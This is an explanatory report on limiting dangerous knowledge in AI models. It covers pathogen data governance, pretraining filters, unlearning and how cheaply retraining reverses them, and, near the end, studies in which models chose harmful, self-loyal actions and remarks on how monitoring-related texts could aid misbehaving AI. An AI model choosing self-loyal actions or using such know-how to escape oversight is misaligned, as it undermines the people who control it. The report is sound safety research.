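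Withholding data matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them and the developer can't withdraw them. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), strict filtering before pretraining takes orders of magnitude more computation to undo than safeguards added afterwards.

The dangerous share of training data seems to be small. Viral proteins make up about 1 per cent of the training data of ESM-1b, an earlier protein model, according to *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built specifically for viruses, and even there only 0.2 per cent of the training viruses infect humans. Removing so little data would hardly affect a model's average error, but nearly all of the harm would fall on the few users, such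 as virologists, who need that data.

### From a forum post to the Asilomar meeting

An early version of the argument, in the forum post *On excluding dangerous information from training*, proposes that developers use a small model to find and remove material on hacking, such as records of known security flaws and techniques for exploiting them. The filter wouldn't have to catch everything, because models need many examples to learn something. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models store less when they see each fact fewer times.

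The post lists several motives for developers to withhold dangerous training data, including fear of lawsuits and concern for their reputation. Cautious companies would filter their data first, and others would follow once standard tools made filtering easy. Governments could then make the practice law. Security testers and armed forces that needed the knowledge could train narrow models of their own.

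One reader objected that a model that lacked security knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning about it. The post's author replied that information about common mistakes could stay in the data because programmers need it, but that they have no use for attack techniques or lists of recent flaws. The reply is plausible, but neither person tested it. The author did not claim that filtering would restrain a superintelligent system, which could invent attacks itself.

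Biologists took up a similar idea in February 2025, at a meeting in California for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. The original conference discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. Its closing statement became the model for US research guidelines and influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories still use. The 2025 meeting ended without a joint statement. Instead, participants spent three months drafting separate appeals, called entreaties. At least 10 per cent of attendees, the minimum for publication, supported 27 of them, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*.

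The entreaty on AI proposes tiers of access modelled on the biosafety levels, along with measures such as watermarks and checks on users. Its summary, *3.1 Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* (Bromberg), acknowledges that many possible safeguards don't exist yet or haven't been adequately tested. A year later, a group that included some of the meeting's organisers turned the idea into a detailed plan, published in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a longer workshop paper by an overlapping group, gives more detail and says that more than 100 researchers at the meeting endorsed data controls.

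The forum post relies on each AI developer to remove data it already has. Under the *Science* plan, governments would control the data before any developer gets it. A developer without approval would then be unable to get the data, but only because governments had restricted the supply for safety.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

The plan sorts data about pathogens into five Biosecurity Data Levels, or BDLs, according to what a model could learn from them. The name is similar to "biosafety levels", but the two scales don't correspond.

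| Level | What the data could teach a model | Who could use them |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern (nearly all biological data) | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Users with a verified identity |
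| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect humans, such as how easily they spread | Users with approval for a particular purpose |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than natural ones | Users who have passed screening in advance |

The higher levels mostly contain functional data, which show how changes to a virus's genetic sequence affect what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that models need such data to learn the most dangerous skills, because cells and bodies are too complex to predict from sequences alone. They admit that several models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If larger models can predict much more this way, the levels will need revising.

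At BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would work in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that held the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY, a system for analysing health records in England, already works this way, but nobody has shown that the method suits large AI training runs. The National Academies describe a similar American system for health data, All of Us, which doesn't let researchers take trained models out. That protects the data well, but it keeps useful models from people who might benefit from them.

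An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply only to new data. Scientists would get decisions by a fixed deadline and could appeal them. The rules would also cover private companies, whereas many existing American rules bind only researchers who accept government grants.

### What happened when ESM3 and Evo 2 went without viruses

The evidence that withholding data works in biology comes mainly from two models, ESM3 and Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 generates proteins. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, leaving viral proteins out of its training data made it noticeably worse on tests about viruses. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences and belongs to the Evo family of models, which Euronews (2026) attributes to researchers from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Together AI. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells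 have a nucleus, including humans), and the model then did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans.

Some of the researchers who proposed the data levels then trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, which its original training data had left out. The model got better at predicting human viruses that weren't in the new data either, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. This is cleaner evidence that the data made the difference, because it compares the same model before and after the extra training. It also shows that people other than the developers can undo the filter. All these tests measure prediction, so they don't show that either version could design a working virus.

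*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* covers more cases, using models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the widest removed all viral proteins and anything closely related. The cost of restoring the lost abilities by training on the removed data rose with the size of the model, which is encouraging for filtering. But that cost starts low. The paper estimates from another team's reported computing time that one retraining run costs about $50, so even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only $5,000.

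### Outbreaks, public data and retraining

Controls on virus data could do harm in an outbreak, when scientists need to share results quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines the early weeks of 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new virus on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The genome alone would probably have fallen under BDL-1, but studies of how the virus enters cells and avoids antibodies might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

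Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020, an expert panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how far the virus would spread. An automatic rule would be safer, such as one that lifts the restrictions as soon as several countries report human cases. It would release some dangerous data, but about a virus that was already spreading.

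Another objection is that the data are already public. Databases hold millions of viral sequences, and no new rule can recall the copies. The plan's supporters reply that the most worrying data are still rare. The commentary *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) points out that few of those sequences come with detailed measurements of how the virus behaves. Fuller (2025), in *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity*, reports that in March 2025 the National Academies knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a completely new virus. This reply is a good defence of the upper levels but a much weaker one of BDL-1, since restricting new sequences adds little protection when so many similar ones are public.

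Public data also make retraining easy. Rice University reports that within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had added the missing pathogen data and posted the altered model on GitHub. Jassi Pannu, one of the researchers behind the data levels, acknowledges the problem in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* and says that nobody should post such data where downloads are untraceable. Filtering works better with access control, because anyone undoing a filter must first find the missing data. Ordinary viral sequences are already easy to find, but the combination could be a serious obstacle for functional data that scientists have yet to collect.

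### Monitoring instead of restriction

The National Academies are sceptical of broad restrictions. Researchers can't easily tell which parts of the training data lead a model to a particular prediction, so they can't pick out in advance the few records that would teach it to make a virus more harmful. The same records may also teach it which viruses are harmless enough to carry a vaccine. A developer would therefore have to remove large amounts of data, which would probably hold back research. Virologists already have too little data. Traverse, Ozonoff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence and Virology*, consider gaps in the world's viral data a bigger obstacle to using AI than the quality of the algorithms.

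The National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy instead. Government agencies would watch for new datasets and test models when one appeared. If someone collected data that clearly linked viral sequences to the severity of disease, for example, the agencies would check whether AI models could now predict or design that trait.

Supporters of the data levels can reply that their plan is already narrow, since it leaves nearly all data open and lets approved researchers use the rest. They can also argue that monitoring may raise an alarm too late. If a dangerous dataset is already on the open web when an agency notices it, the agency can test models but can't withdraw the data. Both sides treat functional data as the main warning sign, but they differ on whether to act before or after publication. Holding back a small class of data for review seems worth the delay if the review is quick.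 The objection that nobody can define the risky data precisely is harder to answer, because Bloomfield and colleagues call their own categories preliminary and want experiments to test them.

### Why competition may defeat restraint

Even if developers *should* withhold dangerous data, it doesn't follow that they *will*. A company that thinks only of its own costs will filter its data when

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,H > c$$

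where $p_0$ is the yearly chance that its model contributes to a disaster for which the company has to pay, $p_1$ is the same chance with filtered data, $H$ is what the company would pay, and $c$ is the yearly cost of filtering, including lost sales.

Suppose that $p_0$ is 1 in 1,000, $H$ is $10 billion, and filtering halves the risk. Filtering then saves the company an average of $5 million a year. If the company already blocks 90 per cent of misuse by checking users' questions and the model's answers, the remaining risk is a tenth as large, and filtering saves only $500,000 a year. These numbers are invented, but they show why cheaper safeguards at the point of use weaken the case for filtering. Some biology developers already rely on such safeguards. For example, the web server for AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts protein structures, blocks predictions for certain viral proteins.

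Lost sales can raise $c$ considerably. Kuiken (2023), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, warned that limiting training data could make a biological design tool less capable. A drug company that wants help with antiviral medicines will choose a rival developer whose model was trained on data about viruses. The National Academies also observe that the most competitive AI systems start from models trained on enormous amounts of general data.

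A rival that doesn't filter also reduces the public benefit of filtering, because anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge needs just one unfiltered model. If ten developers offer equally good open-weight models and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of filtering, the chance that all ten do so is 35 per cent.

Governments compete too. The think tank CNAS (2024) argued that small, fragmented and hard-to-use databases weaken the United States against China, which has built a large genomic database. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission, proposes combining biological datasets so that researchers can train models on them. Neither document is specifically about dangerous viruses, and a government could pool most of its data while restricting a small part. But officials who want to move fast may not welcome a new board that can delay publication.

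### Why restraint may survive competition

A company has a reason to filter its training data even when its competitors don't, because it answers for harm done with its own model. Filtering may also do little to reduce a model's usefulness. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left out viral data although no law required it, and a biology model that is weak on viruses is still useful for most other work.

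For a university laboratory, filtering training data can even be cheaper than controlling access to the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from NTI, a non-profit security organisation, for developers of riskier biological tools to check who their users are. Developers could keep control by running the model on their own servers instead of publishing its parameters. But the article notes that somebody has to pay to run this service for years, and that universities reward academics for publishing their software openly. A laboratory that filters its data can still publish the model and has no service to maintain.

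Shared standards would help because developers now have to judge the risk for themselves, and they reach different conclusions. The laboratory behind Protein Set Transformer considered the danger low and trained its model on viruses. Pannu told Axios that developers have no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, so some guess and leave out viral data altogether. An agreed list of risky data could let them remove less. A company that ignored the list might also find it harder to argue in court that it had taken reasonable care.

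Law is a stronger answer to competition, because a rule that applies to everyone puts nobody at a disadvantage. Laws are also needed because lawsuits alone provide too little incentive. A pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, but a company can't pay out more than it is worth, so $H$ in the formula is far smaller than the real damage. In June 2026 the organisers of a separate Asilomar conference called for developers' legal and financial obligations to prioritise preventing extinction risks. Their statement, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), doesn't propose any rule on training data.

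Controlling data at the laboratories that produce them may be easier than enforcing a rule on every AI developer, because few laboratories can produce the most dangerous data. Funding agencies could make these controls a condition of their grants before lawmakers act. Most of the data in the plan's upper levels come from the United States, according to the notes to *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, a podcast interview with two of the plan's authors. American rules alone would therefore cover a large part of the new supply. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the plan can last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules. Otherwise the work could move abroad, and developers everywhere could get the data from a single open database.

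Without such laws, developers are most likely to filter training data voluntarily for specialised biology models with published parameters, because they lose little by leaving out data on human viruses and can't control the model after release. They are least likely to filter hacking knowledge from commercial coding models, because the dangerous skills are close to what customers pay for and a model might relearn them by practice. For general chatbots, the likelihood of filtering depends largely on whether it can remove dangerous biology without making the model worse at ordinary biology and medicine.

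## What experiments with filtered training data show

Developers can remove much of a language model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by filtering its training data, and in the published experiments this did little measurable harm to the model's other abilities. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its context window. The experiments used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and tested them on harmless knowledge as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

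### How the filters find dangerous documents

A pretraining dataset holds hundreds of millions of documents, too many for people to read, and running a large model on all of them would take too much computation. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built a two-stage filter that needs less. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers that experts had linked to biological risk, and kept 6,178 terms characteristic of those papers. In the first stage, a simple program searched every document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which were more than 90 per cent of the dataset. In the second, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents classified the rest. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

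On labelled test documents, the word list alone caught 98 per cent of those on the sensitive subjects. But only 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were on those subjects, and only 44 per cent when the test included ordinary web pages. The classifier is used to identify the harmless documents among those flagged so that they can stay in the training data.

At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared six ways of detecting material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored most of them by

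$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of flagged documents that are harmful and $R$ the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, did best with 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole dataset. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94, and Chen and colleagues used that one.

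Chen and colleagues also had Claude recheck what the small model had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly *better* on dangerous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the cause was the test documents, which a language model had written and which differed from real web pages. A good score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work.

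### How much knowledge the models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. Their "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4 per cent from the final stage of 50 billion tokens. Their "weak" filter added the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0 per cent of documents there. They replaced the removed documents with ones that the word list had flagged but the classifier had approved, so the filtered models still trained on plenty of scientific text.

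The researchers measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, a public test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The multiple-choice version shows the model four possible answers together, while the completion version has it rate each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
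| WMDP biology, completion | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing scores about 25 per cent on either version of WMDP. The weak filter therefore removed half the model's advantage over guessing in the multiple-choice version and nearly all of it in the completion version. The completion figures are probably the better guide, because multiple-choice questions contain clues to the answer. On the original test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may remain.

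The reduction in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, which Chen and colleagues describe as a relative reduction of 33 per cent. The calculation is

$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%.$$

Each score has a margin of 0.4 points. If those margins are standard errors, the true reduction could be between about 22 and 44 per cent.

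The percentage also makes the result look larger than it is. If the models guessed at random among the four options whenever they hadn't learned the answer, the unfiltered model had learned about 12 per cent of the answers and the filtered one about 8 per cent. Both scored well below the score from always choosing the longest answer on the biology questions. Because the unfiltered model had learned so little, the experiment can't show whether filtering would make a capable model safe. It does provide some evidence that filtering needn't harm performance in related subjects, since scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, prose and code didn't fall significantly. The mathematics results were too noisy to interpret.

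### Removing tokens instead of documents

A filter that removes whole documents discards harmless text and still misses short dangerous passages. Alec Radford knew from earlier work at OpenAI that short passages can affect what a model learns. GPT-2, a 2019 model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a filter that removes individual tokens from training data. Their models were too small to have dangerous skills, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Medicine is a reasonable stand-in for dangerous biology because both overlap with the rest of biology. Only about 23 per cent of the documents in their dataset contained no medical tokens. Their document filter flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only half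 the tokens in those documents were medical.

To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, or if it activated one and was next to a medical token. The second rule lets the filter remove a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter" instead of just the last word. This procedure was too slow for the full dataset, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier reads text in both directions because telling whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program requires the context on both sides.

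They then tried two ways of removing the medical tokens. In *masking*, the model still reads the tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, the training program also replaces each one with a marker, so the model never sees it. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical examinations and matched the unfiltered model on the humanities and on science outside biology. Token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. It also made correct answers to open-ended health questions about 10 times rarer, according to the paper's main text, although one caption says up to 20 times. One filtered model, when asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that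 a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10°C.

### What a 7,000-fold compute slowdown means

The most striking number in the study is a "compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 for token removal in the largest model, compared with about 30 for document filtering. To calculate it, Rathi and Radford measured the filtered model's loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

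$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}$$

where $C_f$ is the computation spent on the filtered model and $C_b$ the computation the unfiltered one would need.

Training the largest model, which has 1.8 billion parameters, took about $4 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the six-operations rule and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. With a slowdown of 7,000, it was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times fewer operations. That unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters, roughly an eightieth as many. A slowdown of 30 corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 330 million parameters.

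The slowdown grew with model size because filtering made medical loss fall more slowly as computation increased. Suppose the loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for unfiltered models and $a'C^{-\alpha'}$ for filtered ones, with $\alpha'$ smaller than $\alpha$. Setting the two losses equal gives

$$S = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C_f^{\,1-\alpha'/\alpha}.$$

The power of $C_f$ is positive, so the slowdown keeps rising as long as both curves hold.

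The figure of 7,000 is less certain than the trend. The largest model in the main series took only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so a slowdown of 7,000 seems to require extending the unfiltered curve well below the sizes tested. The figure also measures how little medicine the model learned from its filtered data, not how much computation someone would need to restore the knowledge, since they could train the model directly on medical papers.

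### Retraining a filtered model

For an open-weight model, the value of filtering depends partly on how hard it is to put the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on 24,453 papers about the removed subjects, in two passes totaling 305 million tokens. The models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one.

For comparison, the researchers protected the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. Before retraining, this worked about as well as filtering. A little retraining on the papers removed most of the protection. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it, while the filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from those articles.

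The retraining took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used 0.06 per cent as many tokens as the original training, so computation is not an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues argue that obtaining the papers would be, since WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests. As with virus data, that obstacle disappears when the material is free to download. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, claims only that filtering works against people who have little suitable data.

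Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, also seems easier to reverse than filtering. Rathi and Radford tested a leading method called RMU, which trains a model to minimise an error of the form

$$\lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2.$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal activity, $h_0$ its activity before unlearning, $x_f$ text to forget, $x_r$ text to retain, $u$ a random direction, and $c$ and $\alpha$ fixed numbers. The first term pushes activity on the text to forget towards a meaningless pattern, and the second keeps activity on the text to retain close to what it was. At first RMU made the model far worse at medical text than filtering did. But the model's loss dropped steeply within a few steps of retraining, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the parameters. Bringing the largest model back to the unfiltered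 level took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

On this measure, document filtering was barely better than unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as resistant as circuit breaking. *DETER* (2026) is even less encouraging about filtering. Its largest filtered model, with about 1 billion parameters, matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical papers after further training on only 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. A method called suppression, which pushes the model away from predicting medical text at intervals during pretraining, raised that to 2.09 million tokens, still only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text.

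The studies probably disagree because they measure different things. Loss on medical papers depends heavily on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up from a few papers. O'Brien and colleagues tested models on specific facts, which take many exposures to learn. If this is right, filtering keeps detailed knowledge out of a model much better than the loss figures imply. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both loss and factual recall in the same retrained models.

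### Why refusal training still worked

Developers may want a model to refuse questions on a removed subject instead of inventing answers. Filtering might make that harder, because a model may need some information about a subject to recognise it. Earlier research on offensive language found this problem.

Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer other requests normally. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, without refusing other requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused other requests almost as often as health questions.

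The researchers think token removal works because the model only has to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text. A model that has never learned medicine can treat unfamiliar text as a signal to refuse. Offensive language is different because it consists mostly of ordinary words that the model has seen in harmless contexts.

Rathi and Radford found further support for this when they trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in models trained with token filtering they were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all questions about a removed subject, but would have trouble getting it to treat two parts of that subject differently.

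### Keeping the knowledge in a separate part of the model

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, tries to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of a model. The training program applies the update

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot \nabla L(x)$$

where $\theta$ is the list of parameters, $\eta$ the size of each step, $\nabla L(x)$ the adjustment that the text $x$ calls for, and $m(x)$ a list of ones and zeros that switches each parameter's adjustment on or off. For text with a dangerous label, the ones cover only a reserved block of parameters. After training, the developer can delete that block.

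Gradient routing may cope better with labelling errors than filtering does. Once the reserved block has learned a subject, the model may also use it for passages that the labels missed, so the knowledge in those passages tends to collect there too. With filtering, the whole model trains on the missed passages. Rathi and Radford discuss gradient routing but didn't compare it with their own filter, so their results don't show which works better.

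A developer who used gradient routing could also keep a complete copy of the model for trusted users. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* considers this an advantage over filtering, because one method produces both versions. With filtering, the developer has to train the second version further on the removed material. Rathi and Radford think that would be affordable, because filtering has most of its effect early in training. When they left the first 40 per cent of training unfiltered, the filter became about ten times less effective.

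*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a method that leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous questions unless a secret marker comes before its reply. The developer's servers add the marker for approved users, and the model still refuses anyone who types it into a question. This could suit a developer that runs the model itself, but it would do little for an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can put the marker before its reply.

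### Information supplied in the context

A model trained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who had the summary. The filtered models scored close to chance without the summaries, but did almost as well as the unfiltered model when given them.

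The same would apply to a model that can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the loss matters less if the user could have found and understood the page without the model. But a model may find pages that the user would have missed, combine several of them and explain the difficult parts. Their test supplied the right passage each time, so it doesn't measure how well a filtered model would do these tasks.

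Circuit breaking prevented models from using the summaries, and models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than models with either alone. But when O'Brien and colleagues both retrained the models and supplied the summaries, every combination of defences failed. Filtering is therefore only a partial safeguard for an open-weight model when the missing information is easy to find.

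A company that keeps its parameters private can use this weakness to its advantage by training one filtered model and giving only approved scientists access to a database on the missing subject. Filtering may also make the company's other safeguards more effective. Rathi and Radford argue that a filtered model would have to reason at length about a subject it had not learned, which would give monitoring software more to examine.

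### Larger models and imperfect filters

No public experiment has tested filtering on a model near the leading edge. By the six-operations rule, Meta's largest Llama 3 model took about 1,600 times as much computation to train as O'Brien and colleagues' models, and about 90,000 times as much as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Anthropic's report doesn't give the size of its model.

Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering works better as models grow. But they warn that this trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses. The number of missed examples will also grow with the dataset unless the filter improves. Suppose, using invented shares, that 0.2 per cent of the text concerns a dangerous subject and the filter misses 2 per cent of that. It would then miss 22 million dangerous tokens in a dataset of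 550 billion, and 600 million in Llama 3's 15 trillion, about twice the amount that O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain their models.

Even Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. When they deliberately added labelling errors, the filter became much less effective, and the first few errors did the most damage. They could compensate by removing more text, including anything slightly suspicious. Large models then learned the permitted subjects from what remained, but every model did somewhat worse on them than with a narrower filter.

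Even a perfect filter might leave the ability in place, because a model can sometimes infer missing facts from permitted documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unsolved problem, including how much harmless data a model would need to make such inferences. It is also unclear whether more capable models need more extensive filtering. The experiments give little guidance because they used small models, which are poor at this kind of inference.

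Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, is more pessimistic about the company's filtering work. He wrote on X that removing only information directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects, and that effective filtering would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. He published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or how large the models were. But his account is consistent with the small effect that Chen and colleagues measured, and it gives reason to doubt that the clearer results from small models will hold for larger ones. Dangerous biology may also be harder to separate from ordinary biology than medicine was.

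### Texts about AI misbehaviour

Some researchers also want to filter training data because the web contains many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model that learns to predict these texts might come to act like the systems in them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with 6.9-billion-parameter models, using the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues as the baseline.

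For one model, the researchers removed most discussion of AI and texts about sinister non-human minds, 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data in total. For two others, they left the data unfiltered and added artificial documents equal to about 1 per cent of the training text. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's described them behaving well. The researchers gave each model questions with two possible actions, one acceptable and one harmful, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action. The artificial documents covered the situations in the first column of results but not those in the second.

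| Training data | Situations covered | Situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most texts about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. It also worked in situations the added documents hadn't covered, so the models learned more than answers to particular questions.

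The evidence that bad examples cause harm is weaker. Choosing at random would produce the acceptable action 50 per cent of the time, so the unfiltered model only slightly preferred it, and adding stories of misbehaviour merely removed that preference. The stories had no effect in situations they didn't cover.

Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra misbehaviour now did better than the unfiltered one. The earlier training on bad behaviour may have made that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

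Adding good examples lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, while filtering lowered them by about 1. Developers could add the examples late, since using them only in the last 1 per cent of training gave most of the benefit. But the models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is very different from acting over hours with real tools. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use, and including it could weaken or strengthen the effect.

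These results fit a distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and tendencies. Technical facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can work. A tendency such as rudeness or dishonesty needs no special information, and a model may need bad examples to learn what to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

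Some texts about AI contain technical knowledge that a misbehaving system could use, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Tice and colleagues suggest removing those texts while adding examples of good behavior. Chen and colleagues also propose filtering out research papers that describe effective ways for an AI system to deceive or sabotage. Few ordinary users would miss such papers, so removing them may reduce a model's usefulness less than most other filtering would. But a model that helps with safety research would need some of them, and it could still find them by searching the web.

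## The argument for limiting what AI systems remember

An AI system with web access can look up much of what its developer filtered out of its training data, but it can't look up what it did last Tuesday or what its user told it, because no web page describes those things. DeChant (2025) argues in *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* that a system's own past is therefore the easiest kind of information to keep from it. Because storage is cheap, a developer that withheld these memories would be doing so by choice.

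Stored memories can expose private information, give a system personal details it can use to flatter or persuade someone, and carry instructions that an outsider planted. They can also change how a system behaves after its developer has finished testing it. Researchers have measured the effects on privacy and flattery, but the claim that memory will change a system's goals still rests mainly on argument.

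### What ChatGPT stored about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied chat histories donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States. ChatGPT had stored a total of 2,050 memories for 65 of them. The researchers checked the message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages contained such a request, so ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of the memories without one.

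A keyword search can miss requests that are phrased differently. But Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a search that covered several languages and allowed for misspellings, and found almost the same share, 95 per cent, among 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

In the first study, 84 per cent of the memories came directly from what users had said. OpenAI said in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, but would not save sensitive information unless the user requested it. The memories don't fit the second statement well. Dash and colleagues found that 28 per cent contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, which can be as little as a name. Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, such as health, and 54 per cent of participants had at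 least one memory of this kind. About half of the memories described a user's psychology, such as a fear of failure. These shares are approximate, because GPT-4o sorted the memories and its labels matched those of human checkers only 74 per cent of the time.

Zaman and Hoque looked at health information and found that ChatGPT sometimes turned a passing complaint into a lasting description, such as a note that the user has a persistent dry cough. They rated 3.6 per cent of memories as a high or extreme privacy risk, the same share as for whole conversations, so their figures don't support their claim that memory keeps a disproportionate share of the riskiest material. The stronger objection to memory is that it gathers scattered details in one place, where anyone who gets into the account can read them quickly.

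Both studies cover an older design that saved separate entries. OpenAI has since announced a system called "dreaming", which combines information from many conversations in the background, and neither study tested it.

### Flattery and persuasion

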